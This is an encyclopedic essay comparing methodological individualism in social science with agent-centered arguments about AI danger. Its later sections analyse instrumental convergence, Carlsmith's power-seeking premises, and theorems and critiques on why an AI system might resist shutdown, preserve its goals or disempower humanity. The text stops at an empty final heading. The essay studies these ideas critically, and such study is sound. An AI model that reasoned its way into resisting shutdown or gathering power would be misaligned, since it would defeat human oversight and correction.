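# Methodological individualism in social science and agent-centered models of AI risk

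## Individualist and structural explanation in social science

Methodological individualism is the rule that social scientists must explain a large-scale event, such as a rise in prices or the outbreak of a war, by showing how it results from the actions of individuals, and must explain those actions by what the individuals believed and wanted. Its usual rival is structural explanation, which explains an outcome by people's relations and positions, or by the rules and incentives they face, and leaves aside who those people are and what they want. Van Bouwel, in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, follows the sociologist Lars Udehn in identifying three periods of intense argument over the rule: around 1900, the 1950s, and the 1980s and 1990s.

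Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence are divided in a similar way. Some begin with a single system that pursues a goal, while their critics begin with institutions, competition between firms, or interactions among many systems. How similar the two disputes are depends on what the older one was about, and its participants often used the same words for different claims.

### Weber's rule and the reason for it

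The German sociologist Max Weber gave methodological individualism its standard form in *Economy and Society* (1922), part of which appeared in English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Weber observed that lawyers may find it convenient to treat a state or a business corporation as a person with rights and duties. For the sociologist, however, such bodies are "solely the resultants and modes of organization of the particular acts of individual persons", and there is no collective personality that could act. Weber still accepted that sociologists would talk about states. People believe that the state exists, take its laws to be valid and adjust their conduct accordingly, so the idea of the state has large effects through the people who hold it.

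Weber justified the rule by arguing that only action can be understood through motives. He used "action" only for behavior to which a person attaches a meaning. Joseph Heath's *Methodological Individualism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the distinction with a cough, which is behavior, and an apology for coughing, which is action. Someone who sees a man chopping wood can ask why, and may learn that he works for a wage, needs fuel, or is working off a fit of rage. A biologist can find regularities in the behavior of cells but cannot ask what a cell's reasons are. Since only individuals have such reasons, a sociology that aims at understanding must eventually examine individuals. On Heath's reading, Weber cared about action, and his individualism was a by-product.

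Weber required an explanation to identify an intelligible motive and to show that people really do act on it. Without such a motive, even a precisely measured regularity remained "an incomprehensible statistical probability". He considered an intelligible motive only a plausible hypothesis until there was evidence that people acted on it. His example of an explanation that met both requirements was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. It is easy to see why a person with two coins of the same face value would spend the one with less silver and keep the other, and statistics confirm that undervalued coins do disappear from circulation.

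The term "methodological individualism" predates Weber's book. The economist Joseph Schumpeter introduced it in 1908, in a German work on economic theory, to distinguish a method from a political creed. An economist can describe a market by starting from individuals without taking a position on how free they should be. Ylikoski (2017) adds in *Methodological Individualism* that Schumpeter meant a special method of theoretical economics. The claim that all social explanation must follow this method came decades later.

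### Hayek's path through the wood

The economist Friedrich Hayek took up Weber's view in the 1940s, against colleagues who wanted economics to look like physics and so confined themselves to correlations. He argued that even if the price of wheat moved regularly with the date of the first frost, nobody would understand why without knowing what buyers and sellers were doing. When an early frost cuts the harvest, sellers have less reason to undercut one another and buyers compete harder for the remaining wheat, so the price rises.

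His best-known example is a footpath. One person crosses a wood by the easiest route and tramples it slightly. The next walker, also looking for the easiest route, is now a little more likely to take the same line, which makes it easier still for the third. After enough crossings the wood has a path that nobody designed or intended to make, although an outsider can understand each choice that produced it.

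The example corrects the common misreading that individualists think of social outcomes as things somebody wanted. It also shows a limit of the method. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces a passage from Hayek's collected works on how one can accurately describe how a footpath will form and still be unable to predict where it will run. The example also contains more structure than it first seems to. The trampled ground is a fact about the walkers' surroundings, and it explains much of the outcome, because a different walker with the same dislike of brambles would deepen the path too.

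### Durkheim on suicide

Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist whom textbooks contrast with Weber, laid down the opposite rule, that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts and not in the states of individual minds. He tested this rule on suicide, which seems the most private of acts. According to The Durkheim Pages' *Suicide (1897)*, he defined suicide in terms of the individual, as a death that results from the victim's own act when the victim knows that the act will have this result. But he studied the suicide rate, the number of such deaths per million people in a given society.

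Suicide rates differed greatly between neighboring populations. In the 1870s, mostly Catholic Bavaria had about 90 suicides per million inhabitants a year, compared with 133 in Prussia and 300 in Saxony. Within Bavaria, the provinces with more Protestants had more suicides. Large families seemed to protect their members, and rates fell during great political crises, when people drew together. Durkheim argued that fewer people kill themselves where church, family or nation binds them closely. Some of this evidence deserves caution. Lederer (2013), in *Sociology's "One Law"*, traces the contrast between Protestants and Catholics to the earlier statistician Adolf Wagner, and finds that religious discourse influenced these "moral statistics" from the start.

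In *Suicide*, Durkheim also argued that suicide rates must have a cause independent of the individuals in a population, because the rates stay stable as those individuals are replaced. The population of Paris renews itself quickly, yet the city's share of French suicides hardly changes. An army replaces nearly all its men within a few years, but its suicide rate changes only slowly. Durkheim considered the objection that each year brings about the same number of bankruptcies and unhappy marriages, and that people respond to them in about the same way. He replied that no such misfortune makes suicide necessary, since some people bear terrible losses and others kill themselves over small ones. He added that the steady yearly number of bankruptcies would itself need a social explanation. He concluded that each society has a collective force of a definite strength that pushes its members toward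 suicide.

Durkheim's argument from the stability of suicide rates proves less than he thought. Suppose a million people who know nothing of one another each have a 150 in a million chance of suicide in a given year, which is the French figure he used. The expected total is 150, and the typical deviation is the square root of 150, or about 12. Totals will therefore stay close to 150 year after year with no force coordinating anyone. But chance cannot produce the gap in his figures between France at 150 and England at 80. Something has to explain why the individual probabilities differ between the two countries, and social ties remain a serious candidate.

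Ties, though, are relations between people, and an individualist can ask how having or lacking them affects a person. The philosopher Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *Methodological individualism*, thinks that even Durkheim's central theories can be stated without any mysterious action from above. Durkheim himself granted that society "has no other active forces than individuals", and insisted only that individuals together produce something that none of them has alone.

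### Rock-bottom and half-way explanations

In the 1950s J.W.N. Watkins, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, turned the rule into a general doctrine about social explanation. In his terms, a "half-way" explanation links one large-scale fact to another, such as inflation to the unemployment rate. A "rock-bottom" explanation traces that link to the dispositions, beliefs and situations of the people whose conduct produces it. Watkins considered half-way explanations unfinished, but not false or meaningless.

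This left Popper with a difficulty that Weber had not faced. Popper denied that understanding has any special place in social science, which on his view looks for causes and tests predictions as physics does. He therefore needed another reason to end the search for causes at individuals. Watkins answered that human dispositions are a natural place to stop because everyone is familiar with them. Heath gives a case in which stopping there looks arbitrary. Stepparents kill very young children in their care far more often than biological parents do. The conscious motives, anger and exhaustion, are much the same in both groups, so they cannot account for the difference. If an explanation exists, it probably involves reactions to infants that people do not choose and cannot describe, and the evolutionary history behind those reactions. A biologist could tell the individualist that explanations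 based on beliefs and aims also stop short of the underlying causes.

Other critics argued that a half-way explanation, one that stops short of individuals' reasons, may be all that anyone needs. Violent crime in the United States fell steeply in the 1990s, and researchers proposed many causes, among them larger police forces, harsher sentences, the waning of crack cocaine and a smaller share of young men in the population. They could test some of these without knowing what any criminal was thinking. New York City and San Francisco policed in very different ways and saw similar declines, which counts against policing strategy as the cause. Heath supposes, for the sake of argument, that the change in age structure explains the whole decline. If a roughly fixed share of young men commit violent crimes, for whatever reasons, then fewer young men means less crime. That would be a real discovery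 even if the reasons stayed unknown or differed from one criminal to the next.

Researchers also sometimes infer motives from statistics. If crime fell wherever punishment became more likely or more severe, they would infer that criminals weigh the consequences, and if crime did not respond, they would draw a different conclusion. In such a case, the rock-bottom account adds little to the finding from which they derived it.

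An individualist can reply that the demographic explanation holds only as long as the share of young men who turn to violence stays fixed, and that someone who knew why they do so could better predict when it will change. This is a good reason to want the further knowledge, but it does not show that the half-way explanation is defective, which Watkins's doctrine needed to establish if it was to be a rule. Little defends structural explanations on similar grounds. *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism*, by Little, Bulle and Di Iorio, discusses a case in which researchers find that a certain way of organizing tax collection breeds corruption among local collectors across different cultures. The researchers may then cite the organization as a cause of further events without first reconstructing each collector's motives. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann have since stated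 general conditions under which an explanation may stop at the social level.

### Four claims that people run together

Much of the dispute persists because the word "individualism" covers at least four claims, and people often treat an argument for one as support for another.

Ontological individualism is the claim that only individuals exist, in the sense that society contains no actor over and above its members. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts some version of it. Watkins did, Little does, and Durkheim came close, although he also counted roads, buildings and written laws as parts of society.

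Methodological individualism proper is the claim that explanations must pass through individuals. Weber, Hayek and Watkins held this view, as did the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster in the 1980s. Durkheim rejected it, and so does Little. In 1952 Watkins inferred it from the truism that all social phenomena are human creations, but he withdrew the inference soon afterwards. Van Bouwel calls this inference the ontological fallacy and finds it still in use in 2011. Little's comparison with engineering shows what is wrong with it. A steel girder contains nothing but atoms, yet an engineer can use the known properties of the alloy to explain why a bridge fell, without deriving those properties from fundamental physics.

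Atomism is the claim that individuals have a complete psychology before they enter society, and that a theorist could deduce from it what happens when they meet. Thomas Hobbes stated it vividly in 1651, when he asked readers to imagine men springing from the earth like mushrooms, full-grown and with no ties to one another. Heath counts Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, among the atomists, and Little adds John Stuart Mill. Weber was not an atomist, since he left open where people's beliefs and aims come from. Ylikoski points out that most later individualists were not atomists either, since they freely mention relations between people.

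That concession led the economist Geoffrey Hodgson to pose a dilemma. If social explanations may mention only individuals, hardly anyone could carry out the program. If they may also mention relations between individuals, then they may mention social structures, which consist of such relations, and the rule excludes no explanation that a sensible opponent would want to give. The second part of this argument goes slightly too far, because the looser rule still excludes explanations in which a nation or a class wants something and gets it although no member has any reason to act. Under that rule, however, the two sides disagree about much less than their rhetoric suggests.

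The remaining claim is that individuals maximize utility. Utility is a number that represents how a person ranks possible outcomes, and a person maximizes it by choosing the available option with the highest utility after accounting for how likely each outcome is. Rational choice theory is the family of models built on this idea, in which actors choose the best available means of satisfying given preferences, which need not be selfish. Mainstream microeconomics relies on this theory.

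None of the other three claims implies this one. A society could consist only of individuals who all act from habit. Explaining actions through beliefs and aims does not require people to hold particular beliefs and aims, or to reason well from one to the other. An insult that provokes an outburst of anger explains the outburst, and Weber counted such cases as understandable. Even Hobbes's mushroom men could be impulsive or reason badly. Weber did recommend a model of rational action, but as a standard to compare with real conduct. He advised analyzing a stock exchange panic by first working out what investors would have done had they kept calm, then attributing the difference to emotion. He thought that real conduct follows the pure economic model only in unusual cases.

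Using a rational choice model also does not commit a researcher to methodological individualism. An economist who treats a firm as a single actor that maximizes profit is using such a model, but has not yet said anything about the people inside the firm.

### How the prisoner's dilemma revived individualism

Many people take individualism and rational choice theory for the same thing because of what happened in the third period of the debate. Hayek and Popper had opposed explanation by social wholes largely because they thought it encouraged totalitarian politics. Interest in the rule declined as that fear receded, then revived with an argument about groups.

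Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued against the assumption, common among theorists of democracy, that people who share an interest will act together to promote it. In a simple example, a thousand firms would all gain from a change in the law, and each firm that pays 100 toward lobbying raises every firm's expected gain, including its own, by 1. Each contribution costs 100 and yields 1,000 for the group, so the group does best if everyone pays. But the firm that pays gets back only 1, so it does better to be a free rider, keeping its money and benefiting from whatever the others achieve. The same is true of every other firm, so the lobbying may never happen even though they would all gain from it.

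Olson confined the point to large groups, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that it can also hold for two people. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and the two cannot make a binding agreement. If both cooperate, each receives 3, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. Two players who reason correctly therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

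This gave individualists a much better argument than Watkins had. A theorist who moves from "the group would benefit" to "the members will act" makes a plain error, which can be avoided by looking at the choice each member faces. Elster used this argument against Marxist theories that explained events by the interests of a whole class. But applying it requires specifying how each participant ranks the outcomes and assuming that each picks the best available. That is rational choice theory, so individualists who used the argument also took on the theory. Elster thought that methodological individualism entailed rational choice theory, an inference that Heath rejects as a non sequitur. An individualist could equally adopt Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, in which people try to reach agreement by giving reasons, whereas the standard solution of a game excludes communication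 between the players. Rational choice theory nonetheless spread into political science as an individualist approach, and Donald Green and Ian Shapiro later attacked its empirical record there.

Individualists and defenders of structural explanation could equally claim the prisoner's dilemma, which does not fit either camp's picture of the other very well. It explains an outcome through individual choices, as Weber's rule requires. But the explanation needs almost no information about the individuals, because any two people who ranked the four outcomes in the same order would reach the same one.

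### Agent-based simulation

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simple actors follow local rules while the researcher observes the overall pattern. The modeler specifies the actors, their properties, their surroundings and their relations to one another, and the program updates these step by step. In the economist Thomas Schelling's early model of segregation (1971), the pattern of neighborhoods arises as households react to their neighbors. The actors need not maximize anything, so the method is separate from rational choice theory. Many social scientists regard it as an application of methodological individualism because it produces large-scale patterns from the actions of individual actors.

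Philosophers of social science who dispute this begin with the word "agent". In the program, an agent is anything that follows its own rules, and modelers regularly use firms, banks, governments or political parties as agents, so an explanation may not mention people at all. Institutions in the agents' surroundings can also act on each other. In a financial model by Hamill and Gilbert (2016), individuals decide how much to save while a regulator changes the behavior of the banks. A researcher may also run a model many times and report only that a larger share of agents with one property leads to a wider spread of another, which is a half-way explanation in Watkins's sense. A defender of individualism can reply that the choices of individual agents still generate that last result. This reply works when the agents represent people, but the method does not require them to.

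## What an agent-centered model of AI danger assumes

Writers on AI danger use "agent" to mean a system that has goals and plans how to reach them, a narrower meaning than the word has in agent-based simulation. An agent-centered model treats such a system as a decision-maker and derives harm from its goals and abilities.

The usual argument that an AI system would be dangerous has five premises: the system has goals; it is good at choosing ways to achieve them; most goals give it reason to keep its options open, gather resources and stay able to act; its goals differ from ours; and it is capable enough for the difference to matter. The conclusion depends on all five, since a system with strange goals but little ability would only be a nuisance, and a very capable system would be helpful if it shared our goals.

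### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) rejected the assumption that an AI system with harmless goals will be harmless. He argued that any goal-seeking system has reason to model and improve its own operation, and that as it improves, it will clarify its goals and represent them as an economic utility function. He then derived drives to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these drives because he expected them in advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to modify their own utility functions.

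The premise that the system chooses effective means to its goals applies rational choice theory, taken directly from economics, to a machine. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's foundational work on microeconomics. Economists offer rational choice theory as a description or an approximation of how people behave, but Omohundro expected machines to come to fit it, because a system that can rewrite itself would remove the behaviors that waste its resources.

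The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the two theses that later writers cite most. The orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed five such means: self-preservation, preservation of one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. His example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people are both a possible threat to it and a source of raw material.

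The orthogonality thesis only weakly supports the premise that the system's goals differ from ours, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and gives no reason to think that developers will produce a bad one. Bostrom's argument also needs a special kind of goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his book, points out that he seems to assume final goals that are stable over time and overwhelm everything else the agent might care about. Humans do not obviously have such goals, and Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, includes "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weak points he examines in the theory.

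### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned the argument into a chain of claims that a reader could accept or reject one at a time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And the models of the world that they plan with represent fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power would bring about. He then stated six premises about the period up to 2070:

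1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
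5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole is the product of the six conditional probabilities. Modest changes in those probabilities can change the product a lot. To illustrate with figures that are not Carlsmith's, six premises at 60 percent each would yield just under 5 percent, and six at 70 percent would yield about 12 percent. Carlsmith's own overall estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He described the original number as highly unstable and said his main hope was to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them.

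Carlsmith's version assumes less than earlier ones. He does not require one system to dominate the world, or a sudden leap in ability. He also tries to do without the idea of maximizing a utility function, which avoids the common objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function. He assumes only a system that plans. He thinks planning adds to the danger because a system whose plans go better if it has more power would work against the people who wanted to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

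Carlsmith is also cautious about the capability premise. He finds one argument for it, made by some writers, suggestive but far from airtight. They argue that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because humans are more intelligent, so humans should fear anything more intelligent than themselves. But chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will be able to control much of the process that produces AI systems.

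### Counting goals

The agent-centered model depends most heavily on the premise that most goals favor the same means. For years, defenders of this premise supported it mainly with examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave it a mathematical form. They used a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues left the rewards unspecified and asked which actions would be optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

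Suppose, for example, that a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single final outcome, or stay on and then settle permanently into one of three others. The system is patient, so only the final outcome matters, and it will stay on whenever the best of those three has a higher reward than shutdown. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4, whatever the shape of the distribution. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99/100. Staying on is more likely to be optimal because it leads to more of the outcomes the system might value, and the calculation does not assume that the system wants to survive.

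The theorem applies to any set of rewards, not only to rewards drawn at random. Take any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, and attach them to the four outcomes in all 24 possible orders. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of the orders and on another outcome in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, whichever rewards one starts from, at least as many orders favor the choice with more options as favor the other. The theorem requires that the states can be relabeled so that everything the agent could do after the choice with fewer options has a counterpart among the things it could do after the other. Shutdown usually meets this condition, because a system that has shut down can do only one thing. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for instance, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore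 favor survival, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's score.

The result depends on how much weight the system gives to later rewards. If it maximized only the reward at its next step, a choice that led to many later options would have no advantage.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals and leaving out the reward for the state it already occupies. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with one lasting outcome has power 1/2, and a state that gives a choice between two has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Their paper shows that the claim that rational agents seek power is not true by definition, though it may look that way. It describes an environment in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal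 with a probability of only 1/3, because the move is a detour for most goals. Turner did soften an early statement of his results for a related reason. As he explained in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, both sides of one of his equations implicitly depended on the same variable.

### When goals are not drawn evenly

The figure of 3/4 depends on treating the four outcomes alike. If the designers have made some effort to have the system accept shutdown, the reward for shutdown might instead be spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the other three rewards are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the time, the reward for shutdown is above 1 and shutdown is best. The other half of the time, all four rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so shutdown is best in a quarter of those cases. Shutdown is then optimal with probability 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8, and the probability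 of staying on drops from 3/4 to 3/8. If the designers could guarantee a reward above 1 for shutdown, the probability of staying on would be zero.

It also matters whether the outcomes' values are independent. If the three outcomes that follow from staying on always have the same value, perhaps because they differ only in ways irrelevant to the system's goal, they count as a single draw, and staying on is optimal only half the time.

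Turner and colleagues concede that the draws may be uneven. Their use of "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but they note that some may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that designers may still find it hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it is a claim about engineering, and the theorem does not support it. They also caution that their results cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that a superintelligent system would seek power.

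Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal. He considers any decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent with power can bring about far more outcomes than an agent without it, so most settings of a retargetable procedure will direct it toward outcomes that require power. Because the result covers systems that choose only fairly well, it avoids the objection that no real system is optimal. However, it still relies on counting settings, and developers do not pick settings at random. In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner accepts that Turner's work describes selection from a whole ensemble of agents and does not prove that any particular agent is likely to seek power. He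 points to later work by Victoria Krakovna as a step toward results about particular trained agents.

### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Philosophers have asked whether instrumental convergence follows even if one grants the even draw. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) begins with a gap in Bostrom's definition. Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow replies that a billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but that he won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

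A common answer is that acquiring resources would have such small downsides for a superintelligent system that it might as well acquire them. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the downsides small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. Under the orthogonality thesis, the theorist is supposed to know nothing about those desires. The argument for instrumental convergence also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) contends that neither of the two main kinds of account supports a dangerous form of convergence.

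Gallow then builds his own model, in which he assigns every way the world could turn out a number for how much an imagined agent, Sia, wants it. The numbers are random, independent of one another and symmetric around a common average. In a single decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the figure of 3/4 in the shutdown example, where Sia has four equally likely complete plans. One ends in shutdown and the other three begin with staying on, so staying on is the more likely first step.

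The model yields three biases. One is that Sia leans toward acts that leave less to chance. The best available option is usually an extreme one, and an act with one certain result can be very good or very bad by her standards, while a gamble over many results averages out to something in between. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

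She also leans toward keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that ensures she will choose the first prize. If she keeps them, she gets whichever prize she now likes better. She therefore prefers to change only if she now likes the outcome where she changes and takes the first prize more than either outcome where she keeps her desires. If how much she likes each of these three outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution, that happens only a third of the time.

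Sia also leans toward choices that lead to further choices. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose among four others, today's prize is the best of the five with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias toward survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with pulling the trigger than with the safe option, so if her desires are chosen at random, she will usually prefer to pull it.

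A defender of convergence can say that the roulette case is contrived. In most real situations, an agent that dies or shuts down loses all its later choices, so the bias toward choices coincides with an interest in survival. Gallow would accept that they often overlap. His harder point to answer is that we can't infer that Sia would eliminate humanity to keep its options open without knowing whether a world without people would offer it more choices or fewer, and other deliberating agents tend to create decisions. He also notes that an outcome can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

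Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. One reply to their forum post on the paper is that developers may well build systems whose current values determine how they judge the whole future. People are roughly like this, and so, to some extent, are current AI systems. Such a system would object to a change in its values, just as a parent would refuse a pill that removed all concern for their children. If the reply is right, goal preservation depends on how a system is designed to evaluate the future and does not follow from rationality alone.

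### How much power, and whose goals

The philosopher David Thorstad further challenges the even draw itself. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) connects this criticism to Carlsmith's argument and separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the weakest.

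The bank example is consistent with the idea that the agent maximizes something, because a utility function can include respect for the law. Thorstad disputes the assumption that the function will contain nothing of the kind. Nearly every artificial system will be misaligned to some degree, since even slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea would count as misalignment. But catastrophe requires a system that gives very little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or gives some other goal enough weight to override it.

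Thorstad's objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is partly about how to count outcomes. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states that a system can enter but never leave. In the shutdown example, this means replacing the one shutdown outcome with nine, in which the system does nothing except count sheep in nine different ways. If the twelve rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the system now enters Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4, reversing the earlier result. If the theorem is a guide to behavior, designers can remove the danger by adding dreams. If that seems absurd, because any sensible system would value the nine dreams about equally, then counting outcomes was a poor guide from the start. The example shows how much the result depends on assuming that rewards are independent. A defender can answer that the outcomes open to a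 working system differ in ways it might care about, while the dreams do not. That seems right, but it relies on knowledge of what systems care about.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting the rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't show which values the agent is likely to have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to have had criminal values, because his upbringing did not shape his values by shuffling them. He says the same of a system trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, and objects that Turner and colleagues' model includes no training.

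Thorstad's evidence that training gives systems decent values is weaker. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had imagined a machine that gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer sooner. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. The reply is good evidence that the model can recognize what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task with tools and little supervision.

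Carlsmith's fourth premise also requires less than Thorstad demands. It requires only that some deployed systems seek power on some of their inputs, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. If companies deploy very many copies of very capable systems, it could be enough for a small share to seek power. But much of the support for his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, comes from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. If Gallow and Thorstad are right that little follows from that idea, the third premise has to rest on evidence about how training works and fails.

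### What the model holds fixed

In the theorem, only the agent makes choices. Everything else is part of an environment in which each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. Other people and AI systems can be represented only through these probabilities, so they cannot revise their plans when the agent changes its own. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking disempowers anyone else. The theorem therefore concerns one system's options and does not cover what happens when several systems, or a system and a government, compete for the same options.

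The model's picture of the developer is nearly as simple. Turner and colleagues write of "designers" who specify a reward and may later want to switch the system off. A real developer is an organization in which one person may discover a fault, another may decide on the release date, and a third may have the authority to shut the system down. An argument about a system's incentives to resist shutdown applies only after someone has decided to shut it down.

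The theorem also omits the market, but Carlsmith's argument includes it. His second premise is about incentives to build and deploy AI systems, and his chapter on deployment treats competition, harm to outsiders and the number of relevant actors as risk factors. In his account, competition makes people more willing to release a dangerous system, but the danger comes from the system, because the third and fourth premises specify that it seeks power "because of problems with" its objectives. If a hundred firms used AI systems to compete with one another and ruined something valuable, his argument would not cover the case if the systems did exactly what their owners intended, however great the damage. Carlsmith says that he is examining one kind of worry among many.

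The most consequential omission is where goals come from. Omohundro's paper starts with a system that already has a goal, Gallow's model draws desires at random, and Turner and colleagues count rearrangements. Actual systems get whatever goals they have from training, which keeps some behaviors and removes others. Gallow mentions that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless alternatives, but he sets this idea aside for the sake of argument.

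Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human agents because people make up their central part. In a footnote, he grants that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, and that his warning about agents more intelligent than humans might mislead if power doesn't lie mainly with individuals. He adds that AI systems could form groups too, and that a corporation without people would not be limited by human abilities and values as corporations are now.

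## Whether agent-centered AI models are individualist in the social-science sense

An agent-centered model of AI danger looks individualist because it explains a large outcome by what one decision-maker believes and wants. But it differs from Weber's rule in its scope, where it gets the agent's motives, how it treats the agent's surroundings, and how it explains the way single acts lead to a catastrophe. The largest difference is that Weber would not let a sociologist treat a state or a company as one actor, while writers on AI danger often treat a laboratory, a country, all of humanity or thousands of copies of a model as one.

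### A rule for all explanations and a claim about one danger

Methodological individualism applies to every social event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of a war explained mainly by an economic depression. Holists may accept that explanation as it stands, but individualists insist on an account of how the depression led people to the beliefs and actions that started the war.

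Agent-centered models of AI danger come with no such demand. Carlsmith, who presents his argument as one worry among many, could agree that competition between firms might be dangerous in itself. An individualist could agree too, as long as the explanation included the people who ran the firms. Suppose each firm releases a poorly tested system because its managers fear that rivals will otherwise take their customers. Critics of agent-centered models would call this danger structural, but the explanation appeals to what the managers believe and want, as Weber asked. The contrast between "structure" and "agency" that the policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe apply to AI risk therefore differs from the contrast between holism and individualism. Pierucci and colleagues adopt individualism by name for the safety of systems of many AI agents, but the usual argument about a single dangerous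 system does not depend on it.

### Whether anyone can understand an AI system's motives

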